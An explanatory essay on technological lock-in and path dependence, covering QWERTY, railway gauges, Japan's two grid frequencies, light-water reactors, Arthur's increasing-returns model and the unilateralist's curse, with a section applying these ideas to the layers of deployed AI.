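# Technological lock-in and the governance of widely deployed infrastructure

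## What lock-in is and what makes a technology infrastructure

Technological lock-in occurs when a technology, or an arrangement that has grown up around one, persists because those who could abandon it would lose more than they would gain. Economists have used the term since the 1980s, mostly in studies of technical standards such as keyboard layouts and railway track widths. Historians and sociologists encountered the same problem when studying electricity supply, roads and other systems in which machines, companies, laws and habits depend on one another. The problem arises again with artificial intelligence (AI), because businesses and public bodies have now made models from a small number of companies part of their daily work.

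Japan's electricity supply is a familiar example of a system that is hard to change. The current alternates 50 times a second (50 hertz) in the east of the country and 60 times in the west. According to The Japan Times (2011), the difference comes from the equipment early power companies bought. The 50-hertz machines came from the German firm that later became AEG, while providers in Osaka chose 60-hertz generators from the American predecessor of General Electric. Tokyo and Osaka are some 500 km apart, and nobody had reason to think their networks would meet, but both grew until they did. Scientific American's *Japan's two incompatible power grids make disaster recovery harder* explains that only a few small converter stations join the two halves. Such a converter is a gateway, a device or piece of software that lets incompatible systems work together.

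The two purchases were not the only reason Japan kept two frequencies. *Electric Grid of Japan before the Great Depression*, a comparison with Germany, points to inconsistent government policy on a common frequency. In Germany at the time, provincial governments were planning their grids and utilities were coordinating with each other.

Japan's divided grid is a product of path dependence, in which the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present costs and preferences. The economic historian Douglas Puffert explains the idea through railway track. George Stephenson, the British railway pioneer, kept the gauge, or distance between rails, of the coal tramways he had worked with near Newcastle, which was 4 feet 8½ inches. Engineers have usually preferred a wider gauge, yet more than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's. None of the equipment first built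 for it is still running, but the gauge persists because wheels must fit rails and a railway almost never replaces all of both at once. Each new carriage or length of track therefore has to match the existing gauge. This process, in which equipment, skills, rules and other systems come to depend on a technology, is called entrenchment.

Path dependence concerns how an arrangement came about, while lock-in concerns whether leaving it would now cost too much. An accidental choice may still be cheap to reverse. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, reserve the term lock-in for cases where a past choice effectively puts the alternatives out of reach, a definition that few cases would meet. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics, remark that lock-in is "seldom absolute". Defining lock-in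 by the cost of leaving lets one ask what would reduce that cost. This definition also leaves open whether anything has gone wrong. For example, it is sensible for Japan to keep two electrical frequencies if converting half the country would cost more than a single frequency is worth.

### When users stay

A switching cost is what a user must spend or lose to move from one technology or supplier to another. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces it to any investment specific to the current seller that the buyer would have to make again for a new one. Closing one bank account and opening another takes paperwork, and a new computer program takes time to learn. Airlines create switching costs on purpose by rewarding passengers for miles flown.

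A user stays with a product when the switching cost, *S*, is greater than *G*, the total gain from the new product over the period it would be in use. The same product can therefore lock in one customer and not another, depending on how long each expects to use the replacement. Suppose a firm would spend 50,000 dollars to move its accounts to a better program that saves 20,000 a year. It moves if it expects to keep the new program for four years, since *G* is then 80,000, but stays with the old one if it expects to keep the new one for only two, since *G* is then 40,000.

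A technology has a network effect when its value to each user rises with the number of other users. The effect can be direct, as with telephones, or indirect, as when developers write more software for a type of computer because more people own it. Network effects are one source of increasing returns to adoption, which means that a technology becomes more attractive to the next adopter as more people adopt it. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled increasing returns to adoption in 1989.

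A technology's installed base is the equipment and users already committed to it, and this base can prevent a sound alternative from being widely adopted. The standards body IEC (1986) designed a household plug that many countries could accept as their national standard. *Safety of world plugs and sockets*, published by the Estonian standards organisation EVS, reports only a few adopters, including South Africa and Paraguay, and attributes the variety of plugs to "the economic reality of the installed base".

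A group can stay with a technology even when every member would be better off if they all switched. Suppose ten offices exchange documents using the same program. Each office gets 1 unit of value from every other office that uses it. With a new program, each would get 2 units from every other office using the new one. Neither program can read the other's files, and an office loses 4 units of value by switching. With all ten on the old program, each office has 9 units. If all ten switched, each would have 18 minus 4, or 14. An office that switched alone would have nobody to exchange documents with and would end up with −4.

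| Other offices already on the new program | Value to an office that stays | Value to an office that moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | 0 | 14 |

If *k* other offices have moved, an office gains by moving when 2*k* − 4 > 9 − *k*, which is true when *k* is at least 5. If five offices moved together, each would drop from 9 to 4 at first. The other five would then have reason to follow, but it is difficult to find five that will go first.

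In principle, the offices could coordinate by contract, with each promising to move if enough others do. Klemperer notes that such contracts seem uncommon in practice, and Farrell and Klemperer observe that ordinary contracts cover only one seller and one user. Coordination is even harder when the offices disagree about which new program they want. A gateway is a simpler solution. If a converter let the two programs exchange files at the old value of 1, an office that moved alone would have 9 minus its switching cost of 4, or 5. Its loss would fall from 13 units to the switching cost alone, which a supplier or a government could refund.

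### Four things that can be locked in

People may find it hard to leave a supplier, a technology, a social arrangement or a set of values, and they can leave one and still be locked into the others.

Supplier lock-in is the kind competition authorities know best. Klemperer gives the example of a printer sold below cost whose owner must then buy expensive ink, and notes that Gillette repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other companies' blades would not fit. If a rival makes cheap compatible cartridges, the printer's owner no longer depends on the original supplier but still has the same printer. Technology lock-in can occur without a dominant supplier. A railway can order locomotives from any manufacturer, as long as they fit the gauge. Typists who switched from typewriters to computers found the same QWERTY layout.

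A social arrangement constrained London's early electricity supply. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, found that British generators and engineers were as good as those abroad. Since 1882, however, Parliament's regulations had kept supply within the boundaries of parishes, vestries and counties, which the country's electrical engineers called "mostly of medieval ecclesiastical origin". Better machines could not have removed that restriction. Hughes traces the law to a value, the British attachment to local government, but Parliament could have redrawn the boundaries even if people had kept that value.

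A hypothetical benefits office that uses an AI model to rank claims by fraud risk can leave its supplier by buying a similar model elsewhere, and can stop using AI by switching to a simple points formula. But if it has dismissed the caseworkers who interviewed claimants, it will still decide claims without interviews. Even if it rehires them, it may still judge their work only by the frauds they catch and not by the people they wrongly refuse, because its targets and training have relied on that measure for years. This is far less than value lock-in in the full sense, which is a lasting narrowing of the values that powerful actors hold or are likely to adopt.

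Schön and colleagues divide AI lock-in differently, into three forms. The material form lies in data centres and supply chains. In the cognitive and institutional form, teaching, industry standards and research priorities follow the dominant type of model. In the governance form, regulators look only at the direct environmental effects of AI and so give no incentive to build anything different. The evidence is a literature review with six interviews, which is enough to identify mechanisms but not to measure their strength.

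### Infrastructure and large technical systems

Many products, such as airline reward schemes, have switching costs without being infrastructure. The most influential account of the difference is Star and Ruhleder's *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure* (1996), which argues that we should ask when something is infrastructure rather than what is infrastructure. The water supply is infrastructure to a cook making dinner, something to repair to a plumber, and a variable in a calculation to a city planner.

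Of the eight features they list, four bear most directly on lock-in. Infrastructure is embedded in other structures, social arrangements and technologies. Its users take it for granted because they do not have to reassemble it for each task. It grows on an installed base and inherits the limits of that base, as when optical fibres follow old railway lines. People notice it when it fails. Most people in Japan could ignore the difference in frequency between the eastern and western grids until the earthquake of March 2011. The east then had rolling blackouts while the west could produce surplus electricity, because the converters between the two grids could carry far too little of it.

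The other features of infrastructure are that it reaches beyond a single place or event, both shapes and follows conventions of practice, connects to other tools through standards, and becomes familiar to newcomers as they join a community.

Star and Ruhleder based this account on the Worm Community System, which never became infrastructure for most of its intended users. The software held genetic maps, research notes and a newsletter for about 1,400 biologists who studied a tiny nematode. Star and Ruhleder interviewed and observed more than 100 of these biologists at 25 laboratories. Most said they liked the system, but most had not signed on. Even the keenest laboratories had only one or two regular users. Many biologists turned instead to the general internet tools that were spreading at the time. Whether people like a technology is therefore poor evidence of whether they depend on it,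 since they can also depend on a system they dislike.

Historians call sufficiently extensive infrastructure a large technical system, meaning machines, organisations, laws and skills that work only together. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018) acknowledge in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* that the term has no agreed definition. They propose that such systems are social as well as technical, large, coordinated and varied in form, and that mature ones also resist change. On this view, an electricity system includes coal mines, power stations and transmission lines, as well as the banks that finance them, the regulators, the universities that train engineers, and the households that use the electricity. Hughes called the resistance to change "momentum" and thought that it took something like a war to break it. Momentum makes change slow and expensive, but mature systems can still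 decline. The cases Sovacool and colleagues collect include electric streetcars in the United States and coal in the United Kingdom.

Much of what makes these systems hard to leave also makes them useful. Greater London once had 65 electricity companies and 10 frequencies, and Hughes contrasts its high costs and low use with Chicago, where one company ran a few large stations cheaply. A common gauge lets a train cross from one company's track to another's. Stable systems also spare people from relearning their tools every year. Klemperer therefore recommends a cautious presumption in favour of compatibility. He also warns that a market which settles on a single incompatible product loses variety and the chance that a weaker technology might later prove better. Uniformity is worth more when the parts of a system must interact more. Travellers can use an adapter when plugs differ between countries,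 but a railway with mixed gauges has to move freight from one train to another.

### The layers of deployed AI

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies this line of thought to AI. Herrera argues that a system becomes infrastructural when others organise their work around it, when taking part in some activity requires access to it, and when replacing it would seriously disrupt an organisation. Many AI systems do not meet these conditions and remain separate tools. The argument is conceptual and uses no new data, but an outsider could check whether a system meets the three conditions.

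What a user experiences as one AI product consists of several layers, and different parties control them.

| Layer | What it is | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that carry out the calculations | The companies that design them and the few factories able to make the most advanced ones |
| Data centres | Buildings with power, cooling and network connections | Their owners, within what electricity companies and planning authorities allow |
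| Cloud | Computing and storage for rent | The cloud company; customers can only reconfigure what they rent or move elsewhere |
| Model | Trained parameters that turn an input into an output | The developer, or anyone who holds a copy of the parameters |
| Application | The product that people use, such as a drafting tool | The software company, which can also exchange the model underneath |
| Agent | A model connected to other software so that it can take actions over many steps | The organisation that deploys it, through instructions and permissions, and the owners of the software on which it acts |

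An organisation that uses AI has most control over its own agents and very little over chips or data centres. These layers also change at different speeds. A company can change an agent's permissions in minutes, while a new data centre or chip factory takes years. Changes in one layer affect the next. When a developer replaces a model, every company with an application built on it has to test its product again. A clerk who uses one of these applications may not know which model it contains until the service stops.

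Control of the model layer depends on who holds the parameters. A developer that keeps them on its own machines can change or withdraw the model for all its customers at once, whether or not they agree. If the model is open-weight, others can download its trained parameters and run it themselves. Its users are safe from a sudden withdrawal, but the developer cannot recall the copies if it later finds a dangerous fault. Whether a developer releases the parameters therefore affects reversibility, meaning how quickly, cheaply and completely someone can undo a deployment.

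## How early adoption reinforces itself

Switching costs and network effects help explain why people stay with a technology that many others use, but not how it gained those users in the first place. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed that it need not have been better than its rivals. He imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and people may drive on either side of the road. At first they use both. A chance event, such as a dog running into the road, might then put one side far enough ahead that everyone else has a strong reason to join it.

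Arthur turned this idea into a mathematical model. Economists then considered increasing returns an esoteric subject, and four leading journals rejected his paper over six years, according to *W. Brian Arthur* (Santa Fe Institute). The Economic Journal published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

### Two technologies and a random queue

In the model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People choose one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and keep what they choose. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Both technologies have increasing returns to adoption, for example because their makers learn from experience how to build them better. Later improvements do not reach versions people have already bought, so nobody needs to guess what others will do. Nobody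 owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract users.

Let *d* be the number of people who have adopted A minus the number who have adopted B. Someone who prefers B initially values it *q* more than A, but each adoption in A's lead adds *s* to the value of A relative to B. This person therefore chooses A once *sd* > *q*, or *d* > *q*/*s*. Similarly, someone who initially values A *p* more than B, and for whom each adoption in B's lead adds *r* to B's relative value, chooses B once B leads by more than *p*/*r*. Between these two thresholds people follow their own tastes, and beyond either one everyone chooses the leader.

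Puffert gives a version of the model with simple numbers. Each person values their favourite technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each past adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. The difference in taste is 2, so both thresholds are leads of 20 adopters (2/0.1). The table shows what someone who prefers B would get from each technology when B already has 60 adopters.

| Past adopters of A | A's lead | Value of A to someone who prefers B | Value of B to the same person |
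|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 70 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
| 80 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| 90 | 30 | 17 | 16 |

At a lead of 20, this person is indifferent. If indifferent people join the larger group, every newcomer from then on chooses A, and the lead can only grow.

Until that happens, each adoption is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. If the lead is *d*, its square becomes either (*d* + 1)² or (*d* − 1)². The average of these is *d*² + 1, so the square grows by 1 per adoption on average. The contest ends when the square reaches 20², or 400, so it lasts 400 adoptions on average. About half of such markets would lock in within some 300 adoptions, but about 6 in 100 would still be open after 1,000.

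Each technology has an even chance of taking the market when the thresholds are equal, but a stronger preference for one shifts the odds in its favor. If people who prefer A valued it at 11 instead of 10, B would need a lead of 30 to win them over, while A would still need a lead of only 20 to win over those who prefer B. A would then take the market 60% of the time.

### What increasing returns change

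One of the four conclusions Arthur drew from the model is that the result is unpredictable. An observer who knew everyone's tastes and payoffs, but not the order in which people would arrive, could work out that one technology would eventually take the whole market. The observer could also calculate each technology's chances, but could not predict which one would win.

The process is also non-ergodic, which means that early chance events do not average out, so different early histories can lead to different final results. Historians therefore should not treat a technology's dominance as proof that it was superior. Arthur mentions that some early clocks, including one from 1433 in Florence cathedral, had hands that turned anticlockwise. That convention disappeared after about 1550, although it would have worked just as well.

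The outcome is also inflexible, because a small subsidy cannot undo it. Suppose A leads by 100 adoptions. For someone who prefers B, that lead is worth 10 and their taste for B is worth 2, so they would get 8 more from A. A subsidy on B must exceed 8 to make this person choose B, and it must exceed 12 for someone who prefers A. Both thresholds rise by 0.1 with each further adoption of A. A government subsidy of 5 would therefore change nobody's choice, however long it lasted.

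Acting early is far cheaper than acting late. A government that wants technology B to prevail over technology A could pay each newcomer just enough that even someone who prefers A would choose B, and stop once B leads by 20 users. If the two technologies start level, the payments begin at about 2, shrink as B gains users, and add up to about 21. If A already leads by 100 users, they begin at about 12 and add up to about 726. Arthur therefore advised a government with a clear favourite to steer adoption towards it at the outset. He acknowledged that a technology's eventual returns may be hard to judge that early, and that exploring many unknown technologies is also expensive.

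Finally, the outcome can be inefficient even when everyone chooses sensibly. In the example so far, neither technology is better for everybody, but Arthur's 1989 article, as Puffert reports it, also has a case in which everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B is worth 4 at first but gains 0.3. The first person chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the second, and B never attracts the users it needs to improve. If everyone had chosen B, all those after the thirty-first would have been better off, and the first hundred adopters would have had a total of 1,885 instead of 1,495. This loss occurs without any element of chance, because the early adopters would have had to accept less value from B so that later ones could benefit.

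Early adoption does not reinforce itself if returns are constant or diminishing. Hydroelectric power has diminishing returns, since builders use the best dam sites first and each further dam costs more. If each past adoption reduced a technology's value by 0.1, people would start choosing the trailing technology once it was more than 20 adoptions behind. The leader's share after 10,000 adoptions could then hardly exceed 50.1%. With constant returns, people always follow their own tastes. The lead still fluctuates, but after 10,000 adoptions a technology's share would typically be only half a percentage point away from 50%.

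| | Increasing returns | Constant returns | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run result | One technology takes the market | Equal shares | Equal shares |
| Is the result always efficient? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can a small subsidy alter people's choices? | Not after lock-in | No | Yes |
| Can an observer predict the shares? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Do early chance events average out? | No | Yes | Yes |

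Increasing returns do not always lead to lock-in. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if their improvements run out. Suppose each technology in Puffert's example stopped improving after its first ten adopters. The leader could then gain at most 1 from its popularity, too little to outweigh a difference in taste worth 2, so both would survive. But when people choose a standard that is useful only if others adopt it, they may join whichever one they expect to prevail, and so make their forecast come true. According to the 1989 article, even rational expectations can make lock-in more likely.

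Arthur cautioned that whether his results applied to the actual economy "remains to be empirically proven". He and others turned to the case of the typewriter keyboard.

### The QWERTY keyboard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why computer keyboards still had a layout that computers didn't need. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had arranged the letters to reduce jamming in his early typewriter, which occurred when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. The arms maker Remington took on manufacturing the machine in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s the United States still had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival companies soon found ways to print without the metal bars that jammed. Some of them used a keyboard called the "Ideal", with a main row of ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. Yet the industry was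 settling on QWERTY by the mid-1890s, just as the original reason for it was disappearing.

David's explanation is touch typing, a method that appeared in the late 1880s and that teachers first adapted to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Offices wanted machines that the available typists could use, and people learning to type wanted a skill that offices would hire them for. QWERTY training therefore became more useful as more offices bought QWERTY machines, and the machines became more useful as more typists were trained on them. Employers had little reason to pay for training in another layout, because a typist could take the skill to a different firm. Manufacturers could change the keys on their machines cheaply, so it was easier for them to fit the machine to the typist than for the typist to relearn the keyboard.

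David generalised this into three conditions for lock-in. The parts of a system must fit one another, as typists and keyboards do. Adoption must bring increasing returns. And people must have made investments, such as months of practice, that they cannot easily recover. QWERTY met all three. David also made the stronger claim that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented a different layout in 1932, now usually called the Dvorak keyboard. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

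The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Puffert agrees with them that the experiments behind the more dramatic claims for Dvorak were dubious. Other experiments, which Liebowitz and Margolis thought more reliable, suggested that retraining QWERTY typists would never recover its cost. They also cited three ergonomic studies in which typists were on average 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster with Dvorak, according to Kay's *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* (2011). Liebowitz and Margolis took this to show "no clear advantage for Dvorak". The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts QWERTY's disadvantage higher, at about 10%, still well below the 20–40% that Apple advertised in the 1980s.

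This criticism weakens the claim that QWERTY is a bad keyboard much more than it weakens David's account of why it spread. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists on other keyboards won some of the early speed contests, which undermines popular stories that a single contest established QWERTY's reputation. They also argued that a manufacturer could have trained typists on its own layout when it sold machines to a new office. Puffert points out that they gave no evidence that manufacturers did so while QWERTY was becoming dominant, whereas David had shown that independent schools and manuals were teaching QWERTY.

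Kay adds that even a 2–6% speed advantage should help a product displace its rivals if nothing stands in its way. The need to retrain cannot be the whole obstacle, since beginners have nothing to unlearn. But they still find QWERTY machines in almost every office, as one would expect from David's account.

Kay then asked whether QWERTY was an accident. A random layout would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of putting all seven letters needed to type TYPEWRITER in the top row, where they are. Somebody probably put them there to help salesmen. The arrangement also suited the machine. Its metal bars hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars were the most likely to jam, so Sholes needed neighbours that typists would rarely use one after the other. In 2013 Kay tested this on the roughly 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports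 that neighbouring bars would have followed one another only 146 times with QWERTY, against 2,358 times with the Dvorak layout on the same machine.

Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY was neither a historical accident nor an inferior standard for its time, and that economists should stop using it as the model case of a bad technology that persists. They are persuasive about its origins, but a layout can solve a problem well and still be in use a century after the problem is gone. Arthur suggested in 1983 that lock-in most commonly occurs when people adopt a technology that suits the conditions of the time, and too much depends on it to replace it when those conditions change. Kay (2011) presents the paper's results as support for David and Arthur on this point. Bozzo (2009) argues similarly, in reply to Liebowitz and Margolis, that showing QWERTY to be tolerable does not refute path dependence.

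Galbraith and Kay also searched some 600 letters and other documents connected with the invention. Sholes's partner James Densmore tried out the new layout in a letter of November 1872 and complained that he "had to unlearn as well as learn". He thought it better for all the machines to be alike. Densmore had noticed both the switching cost and the benefit of a common standard before the typewriter went on sale.

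### Whether people would put a mistake right

In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis turned from keyboards to Arthur's theory, arguing that an inferior technology should not prevail if people can foresee which one will turn out better and can coordinate their choices. One way to coordinate them is for someone to own the better technology. In the case where B starts at 4 and improves quickly, an owner of B could pay the first adopter about 6 to choose it, the next about 5.7, and so on until B had 20 users and could match A without a subsidy. The payments would total about 63. By the hundredth adopter, B would be worth some 24 more than an untried A, and the owner could recover the money by raising the price.

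Arthur leaves this possibility out of his model by assuming that nobody owns the technologies. That assumption fits railway gauges and the direction of clock hands better than it fits most commercial products. But the plan works only if the owner knows how fast B will improve. Puffert observes that people lacked this foresight in the cases economists usually cite, which he considers normal for new technologies in untested markets.

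Liebowitz and Margolis sorted cases of path dependence into three degrees, according to whether anyone could have done better.

| Degree | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | Early events decided the outcome, but the alternatives were no better | Which side of the road people drive on |
| Second | An alternative would have been better, but people could not have known, or changing now would cost more than it is worth | Railway gauge, if engineers are right to prefer a wider one |
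| Third | People could have had something better at a cost worth paying, and did not | None proven, according to Liebowitz and Margolis |

Liebowitz and Margolis regarded only third-degree path dependence as a market failure, meaning a loss that a market leaves in place even though removing it would be worthwhile. Their test is useful to a government deciding whether to replace something today, such as Japan's two electrical frequencies. It is less useful for judging the original choice, which might have been cheap to change at the time. It also does not account for who gains and loses. Two firms may offer equally good products, yet the one whose product becomes the standard takes nearly all the profit.

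Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "lock-in". For Arthur and David, it means a stable outcome that people cannot profitably leave. Liebowitz and Margolis used the term for an inferior outcome that people could leave without great expense, which they classed as third-degree path dependence, and then found no examples of it. David replied that the third-degree category made no sense on close examination. He added in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* that critics had misjudged what path dependence implies for policy.

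The contest between Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS videocassette systems shows that a technology's owners can influence its adoption even when adoption reinforces itself. JVC shared VHS with several other manufacturers, and its cassettes were long enough to record an American football game, which Sony's at first were not. Puffert cites research by Cusumano and colleagues, who found that suppliers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so. Later, video shops stocked more films for the system with more users. Liebowitz and Margolis produced substantial evidence that Betamax was not better for ordinary buyers, although many people believed that the better system had lost.

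Hossain and Morgan (2009) tested lock-in by having people in a laboratory choose between competing platforms, one of which was inferior but had a substantial head start in some of the markets. Klein (2009), in *More Evidence Against the QWERTY Effect*, quotes their finding that in sixty repetitions the participants never got stuck on the inferior platform. This is good evidence that a head start alone need not trap people, but it doesn't support Klein's broader doubt that such effects have any economic significance. Even if the sixty markets were independent of one another, zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 5%. A laboratory also can't easily reproduce the years of practice that made typists reluctant to change, or a technology whose merits become clear only decades later.

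### The harder claim to prove

QWERTY, VHS and the standard railway gauge all support the claim that early adoption can make a technology persist, but they are much weaker evidence that markets get stuck with inferior technologies. Persistence is easier to show because historians can observe what people used and trace why newcomers chose it. To show that an inferior technology persisted, they must also show that an alternative would have been better, and by enough to repay the cost of changing.

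Britain's small coal wagons come closer than QWERTY to meeting this standard. The economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them in 1915, yet they remained in use until the middle of the century. Puffert reports estimates by the historian Scott that larger, modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56% and returned society about 24% on the investment. The railways did not switch, because collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons. Regulations required the railways either to carry these wagons at set rates or to compensate their owners. Most of the savings would also have come only after a large part of the fleet had changed. Once the government had nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War, the wagons were quickly replaced.

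Even this case is open to dispute. Van Vleck had defended the small wagons, arguing that they allowed small deliveries and saved on road haulage, but Scott found that few coal users benefited. Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the ownership and the regulations earlier. Without that figure, nobody can say whether the wagons meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test.

A technology that people abandoned before it had matured is even harder to judge. Arthur thought that steam might have been a better choice than petrol for cars. He cited a 1970 NASA study, which concluded that engineers could design a steam system of about the same weight as a conventional one, with no higher fuel costs. But by then petrol engines had received some seventy years of intensive development that steam cars had not. Robin Cowan's argument that other nuclear reactor designs might have overtaken the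 dominant one faces the same difficulty. If technologies improve because people use them, settling the matter would require a record of use that the losing technology never had.

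## Who makes the early choices

In Arthur's model, early adopters arrive in random order and all count equally. In practice, an early adopter may be a large organization, such as a navy, with more influence than the others. Robin Cowan described such a case in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), a history of the light-water reactor. This type of reactor uses ordinary water both to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the nuclear reaction going. Other types use heavy water, gas or liquid metal. Cowan observed that light water dominated the market for power stations although many considered it inferior. He attributed this mainly to the US Navy, which had adopted it early for submarines and developed it heavily.

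### From submarines to power stations

Different people chose the light-water reactor at each step, and they had different reasons.

| Step | Who decided | What they wanted | What they knew about the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine reactor, from 1947 | The US Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the country's nuclear programme | A compact, reliable engine, soon | They built one rival and took it to sea |
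| Shippingport power station, 1953–57 | The AEC | A working civilian plant, soon | Results from small experimental reactors |
| Export to Europe, from 1958 | The US government, European governments and electricity companies | Exports and influence for the sellers, cheap power for the buyers | France and Britain came to know their own gas-cooled reactors well |
| Fixed-price sales, from 1963 | Two manufacturers and their customers | A market for the manufacturers, a known price for the customers | A few demonstration plants with short records |

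In the autumn of 1944, days after the first large reactor started up at Hanford in Washington State, scientists on the wartime atomic project reviewed possible designs. According to What is Nuclear, a website on reactor history, they thought liquid metal the most promising coolant and expected pressurised water to cause corrosion at high temperatures. The AEC did not commit to one design. In 1947 it funded four new reactors, and the same site's *Nuclear Reactor Development History* lists among them a submarine prototype and a reactor to explore breeding, which means producing more fuel than the reactor consumes.

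Hyman Rickover, the officer who led the Navy's programme, needed a reactor that would fit inside a hull and run reliably for months. The price of its electricity hardly mattered. The *Nautilus*, cooled by pressurised water, sailed in January 1955. The *Seawolf*, cooled by liquid sodium, followed two years later, but its steam plant leaked and the Navy soon replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one. This was good evidence that water was better for submarines, but weak evidence that it was better for power stations, where size matters less and cost matters much more.

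When the AEC wanted a civilian plant quickly, Rickover's team had already begun designing a reactor for an aircraft carrier, a project the government had just cancelled. The Naval Submarine League recounts that the Navy's success led the AEC to give his team the job. The plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, began supplying the Duquesne Light Company in December 1957. Its core differed from that of the *Nautilus*, with highly enriched uranium in the middle and natural uranium around it, but the plant kept the pressurised water, along with the engineers and suppliers who knew how to handle it.

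Public money made it cheaper for electricity companies to build the first nuclear plants. From 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) offered free research and waived fuel charges for companies willing to build demonstration plants, and in 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents. The AEC also supported plants that used sodium or organic liquids as coolants, several of which closed within a few years after technical problems.

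The manufacturers then took on some of the risk. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a complete light-water plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of about 66 million dollars, and Westinghouse made similar offers. Both companies lost heavily on these contracts, which subsidised early adopters in the hope that experience would cut costs later. AI companies similarly courted US government agencies in 2025 with prices of a dollar or less. In 1966 and 1967 electricity companies ordered dozens more light-water plants, before Oyster Creek had produced any electricity. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* describes how commercial firms were enlarging the Navy's design. National laboratories did nearly all the main reactor research and could study other designs, but customers were ordering light-water plants.

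The United States offered loans and enriched uranium for American light-water reactors under a 1958 agreement with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. France had its own gas-cooled reactors, but changed to light water in 1969 after its state electricity company argued that this would be cheaper. Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors for many more years, and Canada stayed with heavy water.

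People learned more about the alternatives to light water as it became harder to choose them. The Navy could have backed almost any coolant but had little evidence to guide its choice. When France chose, it had years of experience with a rival design, but light water already had dozens of orders and several experienced suppliers. Nobody set out to pick the best power reactor for the world. The Navy chose a reactor for propulsion, the AEC chose the quickest route to a power station, and the manufacturers sold what they already knew how to build.

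### Three ways of deciding

A technology may get its start when a single large buyer chooses it. It may instead need the agreement of a standards committee, where any member can block it. Or there may be several actors who can each introduce it without anyone else's consent.

Suppose five actors each judge whether a technology would do more good than harm, and each has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. If any one of them can go ahead alone, a harmful technology stays out only when all five judge it correctly. The chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that someone wrongly goes ahead. The table compares this with other ways of deciding.

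| Who decides | Chance of going ahead with a harmful technology | Chance of missing a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| One actor | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five can go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any one of five can block | 0.001% | 41% |
| A majority of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

When several actors can each go ahead alone, they tend to do too much, because the most optimistic one decides for all of them. A committee tends to do too little if any member can block a decision, because the most pessimistic member then decides. In the early years of the United Nations, for example, the Soviet Union often used its Security Council veto to keep out new members. A single buyer has neither tendency, but nobody else's judgement offsets its mistakes.

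Majority voting does best here only because the errors are independent. If all five actors relied on the same faulty study, they would be right or wrong together, and every figure in the table would be 10%. The table's figures also apply only if everyone is trying to do what is best for all, but the Navy was trying to build submarines. A large first buyer can judge its own needs perfectly and still leave everyone else with a design meant for a different purpose.

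The rules for starting and stopping can also differ. Suppose any one of five companies can introduce a technology, but the technology disappears only if all five give it up. If each company is equally likely to favour or oppose it, there is a 97% chance that at least one introduces it and a 3% chance that all five later agree to abandon it. If each company reconsidered every year by tossing a coin, they would take 32 years on average to agree to abandon it. The technology would persist even if no company faced a switching cost. Real companies also watch one another, so once one has introduced the technology, the others may become more likely to follow and less likely to stop.

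### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named the bias that arises when any one of several actors can go ahead with an initiative alone. If *N* actors each have an independent chance *p* of mistaking a harmful initiative for a good one, the chance that at least one of them undertakes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. Honest mistakes in both directions are enough to cause this, even if nobody is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as the same problem in reverse, where one actor's mistake can block a good initiative.

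In their fuller model, each actor's estimate of an initiative's value is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single actor would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

An actor who understands this should be more cautious than one acting alone. The same problem occurs in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth, so a sensible bidder offers less than their estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious an actor should be when good and bad initiatives are equally common and true values vary as much as the errors do. A lone actor should go ahead whenever the estimate is above 0. One of two actors should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and one of four should require at least 1.

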